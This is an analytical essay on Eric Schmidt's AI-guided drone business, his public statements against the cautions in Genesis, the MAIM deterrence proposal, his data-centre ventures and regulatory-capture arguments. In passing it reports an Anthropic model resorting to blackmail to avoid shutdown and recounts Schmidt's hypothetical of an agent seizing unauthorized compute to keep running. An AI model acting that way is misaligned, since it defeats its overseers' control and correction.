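Perennial makes three drones. One of them, Merops, is a three-foot propeller-driven interceptor that soldiers fire from a truck-portable launcher. It flies at up to 175 miles an hour and uses AI to steer during the last part of the chase. Its main target is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities almost every night. Since a Shahed has nobody aboard, letting software finish the interception raises few of the worries in the books. The remaining dangers are falling debris and mistaking another aircraft for a Shahed.

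Bumblebee is a small four-propeller drone that soldiers can arm with explosives. *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025) describes a strike on a Russian drone team that had moved into warehouses near the border. Russian jamming had already defeated two attempts with ordinary drones. The Ukrainian pilot and his navigator chose a building, the pilot flipped a switch, and the Bumblebee flew the rest of the way by itself. It lost contact with the crew as it descended but still hit the building.

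Bumblebee's software also searches for targets. Pilots told The New York Times that it puts green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles in the video, often before a person can spot them. Ukrainians who work with the drone said a person must still designate the target before it attacks.

Hornet is a fixed-wing strike drone with a wingspan of about two meters. Its manufacturer publishes almost nothing about it, so Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, relied partly on Russian examinations of wreckage. In his account, the drone can fly a route with little help, and its software shows the operator what kinds of targets it has found. After the operator picks one, the drone can lock on, usually from 300 to 500 meters away, and dive at it without further guidance.

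| Drone | Main targets | What the software can do alone | What a person decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merops | Attack drones in the air | Steer the final approach | Whether to use lethal force, according to the US military |
| Bumblebee | Artillery, vehicles, bunkers, drone teams | Highlight possible targets; finish an attack after losing contact | Which target to attack, and when to release the drone |
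| Hornet | Trucks and other military vehicles, sometimes infantry | Fly a route, recognize targets, dive | Which of the detected targets to attack |

All three are AI-enabled weapons by the distinction in *The Age of AI*, and the Pentagon's counter-drone task force also describes them this way. *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract* (Scher, 2026) mentions "autonomous targeting" but says that soldiers keep authority over lethal force. Scher is the task force's press officer, so this is more a statement of policy than evidence of what happens in combat.

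Other accounts of Hornet are less reassuring. According to a Janes reference work, it has an optical system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". The New York Times obtained an early sales pamphlet advertising a platform that adapts to changing conditions "without human intervention". Neither description rules out a person approving each attack, and the pamphlet may exaggerate. Shumlianskyi also reports that Hornets have sometimes changed target and attacked infantry, but he doesn't say whether the operator or the software made the change. If the software did, Schmidt is selling the kind of weapon he warned about, but there is no public evidence that it did.

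Human control also varies in degree. Once a Bumblebee loses its signal, nobody can call it off if a civilian walks into view. Nobody can call off an artillery shell either, but a shell doesn't pursue a moving truck. Ukrainian technicians told the newspaper that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control, and Shumlianskyi describes Hornets missing because the software didn't allow for small obstacles. An operator who only chooses among targets the software has marked may also come to accept its suggestions by habit. Nobody has published figures on how often operators reject them.

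Schmidt said in a televised appearance in 2024 that an automatic weapon making the decision on its own "would be terrible". Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate".

Schmidt's restraint is real, but he may not have given up much. A Bumblebee that can finish an attack without a signal already overcomes the main problem, jamming. A drone that could also choose among many kinds of targets by itself would be far harder to build. An officer in the Ukrainian brigade that flies Bumblebees said building one would take "a waterfall of money". Schmidt's products also appear to meet the rule he favors already, so an international agreement based on it would leave his current business mostly unaffected.

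### What the US military has bought

The company built its combat record in Ukraine, but its large publicly reported sales are to the United States. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards $500 million contract to Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone systems* reports that the Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors early in the 2026 war with Iran, which also uses Shaheds. At the reported price of roughly $15,000 each, that comes to about $195 million.

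| Date | Buyer | Purchase | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Ukraine | AI-guided drones, mainly interceptors | Not public |
| January 2026 | Pentagon counter-drone task force | A new version of Bumblebee, for evaluation | $5.2 million |
| By April 2026 | US Army | 13,000 Merops | About $195 million |
| April 2026 | Lithuania | 48 Merops, without competitive bidding | Not reported |
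| May 2026 | Pentagon counter-drone task force | Any of the three drones, over three years | Up to $500 million |
| Later in 2026 | Pentagon drone competition | Attack drones | Perennial's share not public |

The $500 million is the most the Pentagon can spend under the contract. C4ISRNET reports that the contract ends after three years or when the full amount has been spent, whichever comes first. The company has declined to say how many drones it expects to deliver. The figure also measures sales, so it doesn't show what Schmidt will earn. Perennial is private, and neither its profits nor the size of his stake is public.

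Merops looks like a good purchase if the reported figures are right. A Shahed costs roughly $30,000 to $50,000. Even if half the interceptors missed, each successful interception would cost about $30,000, no more than the cheapest Shahed. Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put the hit rate as high as 95%, and the company says Merops has brought down more than 4,000 Russian drones since mid-2024. Both had reasons to give a flattering account, and Perennial won't describe how its equipment has performed in the Middle East. But several governments have bought Merops after seeing it used in Ukraine, which suggests that it works.

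The later award came from the Pentagon's Drone Dominance program, which plans to spend roughly $1 billion on cheap attack drones. The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family* reports that Schmidt's company was among the winners of the program's latest competition. A month earlier, most of the start-ups competing for $300 million in contracts had failed to produce a drone without Chinese parts. The $300 million was for the whole competition, so critics would be wrong to cite it as the amount Schmidt's company won.

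### Does he sell into the race he warns about?

The New Republic's *The Horrifying, AI-Enhanced Future of War Is Here* puts Schmidt among the billionaires who have found "new ways to profit from conflict" and accuses him of using Ukraine as a laboratory. In the article's harshest line, a US special forces veteran calls some of the Westerners arriving in Kyiv "vultures". The veteran was talking about people who want to cash in, some with unproven products, not about Schmidt in particular, and Schmidt's products have a combat record.

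The laboratory part of the charge is accurate. Pilots told The New York Times that the company recorded and analyzed data from Bumblebee's combat flights, then sent software updates to the brigades. Early Bumblebees needed a professional pilot, but a beginner could fly later ones. The company now advertises its equipment as "battle-tested and proven at scale in Ukraine". But the soldiers also wanted the improvements, since they were using the drones to stay alive, so the testing could benefit them as well as the company.

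Schmidt also faces a charge of inconsistency, because in his books he asks rival powers to agree on limits to military AI while he supplies one side of a war with more of it. A defense source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in the three months before September 2026, most of them with AI guidance. At around $6,000 each, the price Modern Ghana gives, they would have cost about $60 million.

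The technology is also spreading. Russian engineers have taken apart a damaged Bumblebee from near the front, and one Russian report predicted no effective countermeasure in the near future. Russia may copy what it learns, and could leave out the rule that a person chooses the target. *The Age of AI* proposes limiting the spread of military AI, and a manufacturer whose products keep landing in enemy territory is working against that.

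Still, Schmidt didn't start the race to build AI-guided weapons. By the end of 2025 one Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, had delivered more than 50,000 modules that let ordinary drones finish an attack by themselves. Another, X-Drone, had supplied more than 30,000 AI-guided weapons. Russia was adopting similar technology. If Schmidt had stayed out, Ukraine would still have built drones like these, though perhaps worse ones, since a Ukrainian pilot who tested 15 such drones from different manufacturers ranked Schmidt's Bumblebee first.

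His defenders can also point out that an agreement between rivals isn't the same as one side disarming. Fedorov said Ukraine had to field AI-guided drones in large numbers or risk defeat, and it's hard to see how refusing to sell them would have brought Russia to negotiate. Schmidt also says that Russia and China have no rule requiring a person to stay in control. This position is coherent, and weapons makers have long held it, but it can justify selling almost anything until the other side agrees to stop.

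*The Age of AI* warned most about escalation between great powers, and none of these drones is anything like a system that could start a nuclear war in seconds. But thousands of American-made drones are now hitting targets inside a nuclear-armed country, and software guides most of the attacks. A misidentified target there could have consequences well beyond the loss of one truck, though no such incident is publicly known.

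### Is the strike drone defensive?

The easiest defense of Schmidt's business is that it protects cities from attack drones, and for Merops that defense is strong. Inside Unmanned Systems reports, however, that he originally set out to build attack drones, and that Ukrainian officials persuaded him that stopping Shaheds was more urgent. He deserves some credit for listening to them, but he went on to build the attack drones as well.

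Hornet mainly destroys trucks and other military vehicles, often far behind the front. Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets* describes Ukraine using it to disrupt Russian supply lines into Crimea. Its range has grown from the roughly 90 miles advertised in early 2025 to more than 200 kilometers (about 125 miles), according to Janes's source. Protecting an apartment building from an incoming Shahed doesn't require that range or the ability to hit trucks.

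The Pentagon's task force nevertheless lists Hornet among its purchases for defense against drones. The label has some basis, because destroying an enemy's drone teams or their supplies is one way to stop their drones. The Bumblebee strike on the warehouses had that aim. It hit an outside wall, and it's unclear whether it harmed anyone, but the pilot expected the Russian drone team to move elsewhere. Still, this reasoning is too broad, since it would also classify a bomber as an air defense system.

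A weapon can also be called defensive because of the war it is used in. Russia invaded Ukraine, and a country under attack may strike the invader's supply lines, so Hornet is defensive in this sense when Ukraine uses it. But this argument depends entirely on the customer, and Ukraine is no longer the only user. American soldiers have trained with Hornets in Poland, presumably to deter Russia. *US Marines test Perennial Autonomy drones for recon and attack* (Singsit, 2026) describes several days of training and demonstrations with the 2nd Marine Division. In May 2026 the task force said that US forces in the Middle East were already using all three drones, but it didn't say whether Hornets had attacked anything there.

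Schmidt could reply that he never promised to build only defensive weapons, and that his books take military strength for granted. That is a better argument than calling Hornet defensive. It also means that Merops's good record isn't enough to decide whether he should sell strike drones, particularly after his company won a place in a program that buys attack drones.

Bumblebee is also hard to reconcile with the defensive account. In one attack on a Russian howitzer, two Bumblebees opened its shelter and an ordinary drone flew inside. A third Bumblebee then scattered ten small anti-personnel mines around the site. The Ukrainian brigade, not Schmidt, chose that payload. But a mine explodes under whoever steps on it, without any person deciding at that moment. A manufacturer can program its drone to wait for a human decision and still have little say over what the customer attaches to it.

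### Has he told readers about the company?

Schmidt has been open about the business at some times but not others. At Stanford in 2024 he called himself "a licensed arms dealer", and in July 2025 he appeared with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to announce their partnership. But he declined repeated requests to comment for *The New York Times*'s article, and the changing company names have made his role harder to follow.

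Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because Russia would like to know where Perennial builds its drones, how they navigate and which units fly them. To judge a conflict of interest, readers only need to know that the person telling them about drones also makes them.

This matters most for his articles on drone warfare, because he wrote them while entering the business. In the fall of 2023, the year he founded White Stork, he argued in a *Time* opinion piece that "modern warfare now transforms at startup speeds". The New Republic quotes the piece without saying whether *Time* told its readers about the company. If it didn't, they missed something important, because an argument that war now changes at the speed of start-ups is also an argument for buying from them.

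The piece was more than an advertisement. Schmidt rejected the idea that drones make war cleaner, a point that someone selling drones might have left out. He had also seen the front, which few American commentators had done. But he had left his investments out of the author note for his 2021 newspaper essay and his 2022 letter on chip subsidies. Readers of his articles on drones therefore have good reason to check for a disclosure rather than assume that he or the editor would have added one.

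## Do Schmidt's public statements match the cautions in Genesis?

Two years later *Time* ran another essay by Schmidt, *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, and this time he disclosed an interest. He describes a cyberattack that Anthropic had detected and calls Anthropic "a company which I am invested in". The author note mentions the aerospace manufacturer he runs but not his drone company. Schmidt wrote the essay for the second anniversary of Kissinger's death, in November 2025, and argues that progress since the fall of 2024 had made the risks in *Genesis* more urgent. He has said a great deal about AI elsewhere, so readers can check whether he gives the same warnings when he isn't writing about the book.

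### Four cautions in *Genesis*

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie make four recommendations that are specific enough to compare with later statements:

1. Human control: people should "retain and exercise the power of conscious choice", a passage that Losey quotes in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*.
2. Understanding: people should be wary of machines whose reasoning they can't follow. Otherwise, in a phrase quoted by Publishers Weekly, they may slip back into "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority".
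3. Alignment: nobody should allow an AI more intelligent than humanity to emerge unless it shares human values. According to The Washington Times (2024), the three also reject the idea of training a machine to understand people and then hoping it will respect them.
4. Cooperation: Washington and Beijing should negotiate over AI, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons.

The recommendation about human control is less strict than it sounds. Losey also quotes the three as believing that some risks in diplomacy and defense "can be managed successfully only by AI itself". They think it may be riskier to leave security to fallible people than to let machines take on responsibility early. When the book came out, Schmidt and Mundie wrote in TIME that people would almost certainly need AI to control AI. Such a flexible position would be hard to contradict, so public statements that agree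 with it don't prove much.

### Who should set the rules?

In May 2023 Schmidt thought AI companies should write the rules for AI. He told NBC's *Meet the Press* that governments would write rules too early and too restrictively, and that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible". Fortune reports that he preferred "an agreement among the key players" not to cut corners. He also wanted international agreement on how to prevent the worst uses of AI, though he didn't want his own government to write rules yet.

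Kissinger, who finished his last chapter of *Genesis* that November, disagreed. He told Schmidt that technology people didn't understand history or politics and that Schmidt "should not be in charge of anything". Losey reports that Schmidt told this story in a March 2025 video for the Nixon Foundation and agreed that more people from outside technology should be making the decisions.

Schmidt had already said something similar on public radio in February 2025. According to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), he said technology leaders get AI's effects wrong because these are "really social and moral questions" while companies are "trying to maximize their revenue". He was partly proud to see his friends from the industry share the stage at President Trump's inauguration, but he also worried about business crossing a line.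 "I would like our country to be run by our political leadership," he said. NPR, which produced the interview, disclosed that the Schmidt Family Foundation helps fund it.

These positions are partly compatible, since engineers may know best what a model can do while elected officials decide what society will accept. But in 2023 Schmidt wanted the companies to decide both, and in 2025 he gave a good reason why they shouldn't. He didn't mention that he had changed his mind or endorse any particular law.

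In July 2026 he went a little further by signing "We Must Act Now", an open letter from more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives. Sunil (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*, counts 16 Nobel laureates among them. The signers said, according to SantaBanta's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026), that governments must prepare now for AI's effects on the economy. That position differs greatly from complaining about premature regulation. However, the letter was mainly about jobs and economic disruption, and a government could follow all of its recommendations without restricting what AI companies build.

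### When should people stop?

Schmidt has been most consistent about systems that nobody understands. At Harvard on 18 November 2024, the day before *Genesis* came out, he said there is a boundary past which "we don't know what they are doing, and we should stop". Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) reports that he and the political scientist Graham Allison also wanted strict human control over AI capable of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and uses the gains to improve further.

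A month later he told ABC News that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". He added that people must make sure the AI can't prevent this, according to Fortune (2024). These remarks are more useful than most of *Genesis* because he named a condition and said what people should consider doing once it is met.

In the 2025 *Time* essay, Schmidt imagines a business owner who leaves an AI agent running overnight to improve a supply chain. The agent concludes that it must keep running to finish the job, so it takes far more computing power than the owner authorized. Schmidt also worries about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because their makers can't control what happens after release. He notes that nuclear powers agreed to restrict exports of enriched uranium and plutonium, and that nothing similar exists for AI. All of this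 fits the book, but as a remedy he only calls for "new ways" to keep humanity in command.

A few days later Schmidt was back at Harvard for an event that almamater.at's *Kissinger and the Future of AI* dates to 2 December 2025. He said that people in San Francisco expected recursive self-improvement within two years, and that he would double that to four, "which is really soon". The Sociable, a website hostile to him, quotes the remarks.

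In the headline of *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026), a blog post from 29 November 2026, Schmidt calls recursive self-improvement so shocking that he can't keep up with it and says "it is happening now". A blog headline is thin evidence of what he meant, but if it quotes him correctly and is taken at face value, the condition he described to ABC has arrived in less than one year.

Schmidt isn't known to have called for any AI system to be unplugged. In September 2026, dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026) repeated his advice to "turn it off" if AI becomes too advanced for people to understand, though the remark may be older than the article. In his defense, that advice was about AI that people can't understand. For AI that can improve itself, he told ABC only that people should *think* about unplugging it, and at Harvard he described recursive self-improvement as AI learning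 on its own. A laboratory where engineers still direct the models that write its code might not meet that description. But if he believes AI hasn't crossed that line, his statement that "it is happening now" is confusing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt's most detailed policy proposal since *Genesis* is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he published in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They worry that one country will try to build superintelligence before everyone else, and that it might then dominate its rivals or lose control of what it built. Either outcome would be terrible for the rivals, so they have a strong reason to interfere before it happens.

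The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Suppose country A starts a project that could give it a permanent lead. Country B learns of it through its spies and can ruin the model's training with a covert cyberattack. If that fails, B can threaten to strike the data centers. If A expects this response, it gains little by starting. B holds back from starting its own project for the same reason, and neither country has to trust the other or sign an agreement.

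Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks on data centers. They present MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between major powers whether or not anyone wants it, and they want governments to keep it stable. They contrast it with proposals to seize a monopoly on superintelligence or to disable the world's AI chips in a single act.

Deterrence works only against governments with something to lose, so the paper has a separate plan for terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect their models from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. The paper also encourages countries to use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

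Much of this agrees with *Genesis*. In a passage quoted by Bayesian Investor, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie predict "a security dilemma of existential nature" in the days before the first superintelligence, and MAIM is an attempt to live with that dilemma. They also ask how people can speed up only the desirable kinds of AI while delaying the others. MAIM is at least an answer to the question of delay. Schmidt and his new co-authors also oppose a crash program to build superintelligence, which a US congressional commission proposed in 2024. They argue, in a line quoted by The Week (2025), that such a program "assumes that rivals will agree to an enduring imbalance or omnicide".

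But the hope in *Genesis* is for negotiation, whereas MAIM relies on fear. Kissinger might not have minded, since he spent years working on both deterrence and arms control during the Cold War. The larger difference is that MAIM might buy time for alignment research but doesn't reward anyone for doing it. Country B would have almost as much reason to sabotage a perfectly aligned superintelligence as a dangerous one, because B's problem is that it belongs to Country A.

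*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a scholarly paper on how states should handle advanced AI, treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race because it slows both sides down. But it doubts that deterrence can be a permanent solution, and warns of military escalation. If companies learn to protect their AI projects from hackers and other saboteurs, missile strikes are the only remaining threat, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable. This objection is awkward for Schmidt because his own plan includes protecting models from theft, and the same defenses would help keep saboteurs out.

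MAIM also requires each government to judge correctly, and in time, which of its rival's projects are dangerous. At the 2024 Harvard event, Allison and Schmidt had discussed the risk that a country that fears falling behind for good will strike first, and MAIM relies on the same fear to keep the peace.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is hard to read as a sales pitch, because its advice to hold back mostly doesn't fit Schmidt's investments. The most ambitious American AI projects, including any at Anthropic, would face the threat of sabotage, as would large data centers, which Schmidt would soon be planning to build. The advice to compete, in the section on economic and military strength, does fit his investments. He was already making drones, and in the month the paper appeared he became chief executive of Relativity Space after buying a controlling interest in it.

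### Electricity and the race with China

Schmidt's statements on energy are harder to reconcile with *Genesis*. On 1 October 2024, according to the critical newsletter Disconnect, he spoke at an energy summit held by SCSP, the think tank he funds. The book came out seven weeks later. When an interviewer asked whether AI's demand for electricity was compatible with climate goals, he answered, "We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway," and said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". According to ITPro, he expected companies to save energy on their own to avoid large power bills. Business Insider reports that in the same discussion he described AI as "the arrival of an alien intelligence" and admitted that "we may make mistakes with respect to how it's used".

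Schmidt was talking about electricity, and someone can want plenty of power for AI and still want strict limits on dangerous models. But more electricity can speed up desirable and undesirable kinds of AI alike. If he wanted to speed up only some of them, he needed to say what would hold back the rest, and he hasn't done that on this subject.

In April 2025, Schmidt told the House committee that "our energy system will become the Achilles heel of our AI ambitions". Wang testified at the same hearing, as Johnson (2025) notes in *we need the energy in all forms, renewable, non-renewable, whatever*. Schmidt and Wang had published *Superintelligence Strategy* a month earlier.

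At SCSP's AI exposition that June and a separate industry gala in Washington, Goldman heard mostly about national survival and beating China. She wrote that nobody was worrying about the news that a new Anthropic model had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Schmidt had described a very similar danger to ABC six months earlier. The exposition wasn't a statement by Schmidt, and Goldman couldn't have heard every session. Still, his organization ran the event and could easily have centered it on the subject of his own book.

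In December 2025 Schmidt announced that his new company, Bolt Data & Energy, would build data centers in West Texas. (The Revolving Door Project dates Bolt's founding to 2026, which is slightly late.) He wanted to create "the largest and most efficient data center company in the world", according to *Bolt Data Partners with TPL to Develop data Center Campuses* (Oladimeji, 2025). Bolt had raised $150 million, a third of it from Texas Pacific Land, which owns the 882,000 acres where Bolt hopes to build. *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business* (Blum, 2026) reports a plan to start with one gigawatt of power from natural gas and grow to ten gigawatts, enough for about seven million homes. Schmidt named Google and Anthropic as possible customers, and he has had a stake in both.

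Schmidt has connected his company, Bolt, with Kissinger. In *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger* (Blum, 2026), he recalls Kissinger's belief that periods of great change demand "responsibility and action, not detachment", and says this shapes his approach to AI. He then calls energy the biggest bottleneck facing AI and gives this as his reason for founding Bolt. He promises that Bolt will help AI develop responsibly, but neither of Blum's articles mentions any safety condition for customers. A data center owner could require one, such as outside testing before a large training run. This would be a simple way for Schmidt to apply the cautions in *Genesis* to his business, though customers who disliked the condition could go elsewhere.

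In *Eric Schmidt: big tech should power its own AI ambitions* (2026), an opinion piece published in March, Schmidt urged technology companies to build data centers next to their own power plants instead of relying on the public grid. Bolt plans to build this kind of data center. The caption under his photograph identifies him as Bolt's co-founder and chairman, which is better disclosure than he gave in 2021 or 2022, but the article itself never mentions the company. A reader who hadn't heard of Bolt wouldn't learn that he was recommending his own product.

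His argument is still reasonable. When data centers draw on the grid, utilities often have to upgrade it, and households can end up paying part of the cost. But he also wrote that energy "will determine whether the United States wins the AI race", a year after warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a bid for dominance would provoke China. He could reply that he opposes only a bid for superintelligence, and that the paper encourages ordinary competition. But then he needs to say at what point trying to win the race becomes a bid for superintelligence, particularly if he thinks AI has begun to improve itself.

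In Schmidt's account, the pressure not to slow down has grown. At Harvard in 2024, he said that even a lead of a few months could become much larger. In mid-2026, according to ZN.ua's *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*, he said that China was only half a year behind in AI and that American export controls had failed to stop it. In an interview with Norway's sovereign wealth fund that October, he denied that AI was a financial bubble. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026) reports that he cited Anthropic's revenue, which he said was growing twice as fast as Google's ever had.

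### Which changes follow the money?

The table sorts Schmidt's main statements by how well they fit the four cautions. "Changed" means he later took a different position or moved away from the book's.

| Date | What he said | Fit with *Genesis* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Companies should set the guardrails, not government | Changed by February 2025 |
| October 2024 | Better to bet on AI than to constrain it for the climate | Contradictory |
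| November and December 2024 | Stop when nobody knows what a system is doing; think about unplugging one that improves itself | Consistent |
| February 2025 | Companies pursue revenue, and political leaders should run the country | Consistent |
| March 2025 | Threats of sabotage can deter a bid for superintelligence | Consistent on restraint; changed on cooperation |
| November 2025 | Humanity must find ways to stay in command of AI | Consistent |
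| December 2025 to March 2026 | Build far more computing power and win the race | Contradictory |
| July 2026 | Governments must prepare for AI's economic effects now | Consistent |
| November 2026 | Recursive self-improvement is happening now | Can't tell |

The two contradictory marks are both about speed. Schmidt has asked for as much electricity as possible in some statements and for restraint in others, without connecting the two. A defender could dispute the marks because *Genesis* is hopeful about what AI can do for health and prosperity, and those benefits require electricity. The marks would be unfair if Schmidt had attached any conditions to expanding the power supply, but he has not.

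Schmidt expressed his views on energy in October 2024, more than a year before he announced Bolt, so the company can't be the original reason for them. But he already owned Alphabet shares and other AI investments that would benefit from plentiful power. His remedy changed after he founded Bolt. In April 2025 he wanted energy from any source, and by March 2026 he was recommending on-site power in particular. He had also stopped dismissing climate goals and begun to talk about "minimizing climate impact", with natural gas first and renewables and nuclear power later. He didn't explain either change. He may have learned more about the grid while planning the company, but both changes suited a business that needs customers and public consent.

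Schmidt's move from negotiation toward deterrence is different, since he and his co-authors gave their reasons at length and it doesn't obviously make him richer. His change of mind about who should make the rules also looks honest, because he gave a reason for it and his 2023 position would have been at least as convenient for an investor in AI companies.

But that change may not extend to his own industry. The opinion piece on data centers begins with a pledge not to raise consumers' electricity prices, which technology executives had just signed at the White House. Schmidt noted that at least six states were considering a halt to data center construction. He called the pledge "a good start" and asked companies to do more, but he didn't ask the government to require any of it.

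## Would the regulation these authors endorse protect large companies?

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman asks governments to regulate his own industry through licenses, audits and control over the supply of chips. Critics say that such rules protect established companies from competitors, because a rich company can afford to follow them and its challengers can't.

This charge is easier to test than most because it is partly about the effects of regulation. Anyone can estimate who would pay for a rule without knowing why somebody proposed it.

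### Why would a company want rules?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation rather than have it imposed on them, and that it mostly benefits them. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitutes (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) and price-fixing. Control over entry is often worth more than money, because a subsidy attracts new competitors who claim a share of it.

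Many of his examples came from transport. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes in the United States, had not let in a new major airline since 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen for decades, even though the freight they carried grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for licenses arrived each year.

The most telling example in George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" is a pair of truck weight limits. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road in either case, so the difference makes sense only as protection for the railroads. A critic who suspects capture in an AI law should look for similar distinctions that protect large companies without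 reducing risk.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture." An anniversary essay in ProMarket says he overclaimed. But critics of AI executives can rely on a weaker claim than his. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), argues that a rule can make people safer and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can far more easily afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell.

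Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983 when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, offers an explanation of how such rules win public support. While reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that companies didn't always oppose expensive ones, and that some even feared he would get rid of them. He compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can sell liquor while the bars are shut. The theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol.

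### The charge comes to AI

In 2023 several technology investors applied these ideas to AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, called AI chief executives bootleggers who wanted "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from start-ups and open-source competitors. Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark had an audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!", that is, of the established firm. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, reports that Gurley accused the leading companies of talking down open-source AI because it was their biggest threat. He had seen something similar when cities wanted free public wi-fi from Tropos, a start-up he had backed, and Verizon and Comcast lobbied for a Pennsylvania law to protect themselves.

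Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, wrote on his blog, Hardcore Software, that a company that begs for regulation is probably suffering from hubris. In his view, it believes that it has a huge lead, which rules would lock in, and that it knows where the technology is going. AT&T misjudged where technology was going in its 1982 antitrust settlement, when it kept its long-distance business and treated mobile phones as an afterthought.

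Sinofsky's point shows a weakness in the comparison with bootleggers. A Sunday law closes the bars and leaves the bootlegger alone, but an AI license would bind the company that asked for it. That company is more like the owner of a large bar who supports an expensive liquor license. He has to be confident that he'll get one, that the cost will hurt his competitors more, and that the licensing board won't use its power against him later.

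The critics have financial interests too. Mollman notes that venture capitalists stand to gain if their start-ups can challenge the leaders. Confino (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which was then giving away its Llama models, and that his firm wouldn't name the "big companies" he meant. As The Decoder summarizes it, his remedy is for companies of every size to build AI aggressively without government interference, which would benefit his investments. He also suspects AI safety researchers of being bootleggers if somebody pays them to worry, but by that standard an investor who profits when AI companies grow is at least as suspect.

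Andreessen concedes that Baptists can be right and that attacking people's motives isn't enough, so it makes sense to look at the rules themselves.

### What did Suleyman ask for?

Suleyman and Bhaskar want governments to license "the most sophisticated AI systems". In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), published the week their book came out, Suleyman gave aircraft as his model, calling them "unbelievably safe" and crediting "an extremely strict licensing regime". He said he would rather regulate too early and slow some innovation than regulate too late. But he also said that companies would be "welcoming government in" once their models were 100 times larger than the leading models of 2023.

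Aviation is a good test because Stigler used it as well. The Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares protected established airlines. Congress began to dismantle those controls in 1978, and new airlines entered the market while the government went on certifying planes and pilots for safety. A country can therefore have strict safety licensing without shutting out competitors. But Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. Certification may be part of the reason, though the cost of developing a jet would probably deter most newcomers anyway.

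Suleyman's proposal for chips is more awkward for him because it would in effect have made his own company's promises a condition of doing business for everybody else. Gordon (2023), in *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'*, reports that he wanted the United States to make every buyer of Nvidia chips sign "at least the voluntary commitments" that seven AI companies, including his company Inflection, had made at the White House that July. The companies had promised to test models before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways to show when content is AI-generated.

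Still, keeping those promises wouldn't have burdened most competitors much, and Suleyman said buyers should probably have to do more. The idea also wasn't obviously convenient for his investors. One of them, Nvidia, sells more chips when customers don't have to make such promises.

Some of his other proposals would be no harder on small companies than on large ones. For example, he wants a minimum share of research money to go to safety. If the minimum were 10%, a company with a $10 million research budget would have to spend $1 million on safety, and one with a $10 billion budget would have to spend $1 billion. Licenses and audits would be harder on small companies, because much of the cost is the same for a company of any size.

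### What a fixed cost does

Suppose that a rule costs every AI company $5 million a year in lawyers, testers and auditors, whatever its size.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if the rule exempts firms below $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $400 million | 1.25% | None |
| $50 million | 10% | None |
| $5 million | 100% | None |

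Without an exemption, complying with the rule would use up everything the smallest company earns and barely affect the largest. The exemption means that only large companies pay, which gives start-ups a slight advantage. Because of the cutoff, a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million suddenly owes 1% of its revenue, which is annoying for a successful business but doesn't prevent new ones from starting.

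AI start-ups often spend investors' money for years before they earn much, so the funds they have raised are a better measure than revenue. Inflection raised about $1.5 billion, and $5 million would have been roughly a third of 1% of that. A start-up with $10 million in the bank couldn't spare $5 million, but it couldn't train a frontier model either. An extra $5 million is unlikely to stop a company that already needs hundreds of millions of dollars to train a competitive model, although two writers at Econlib argue that the capital needed for AI makes entry difficult and that regulatory capture makes it "virtually impossible".

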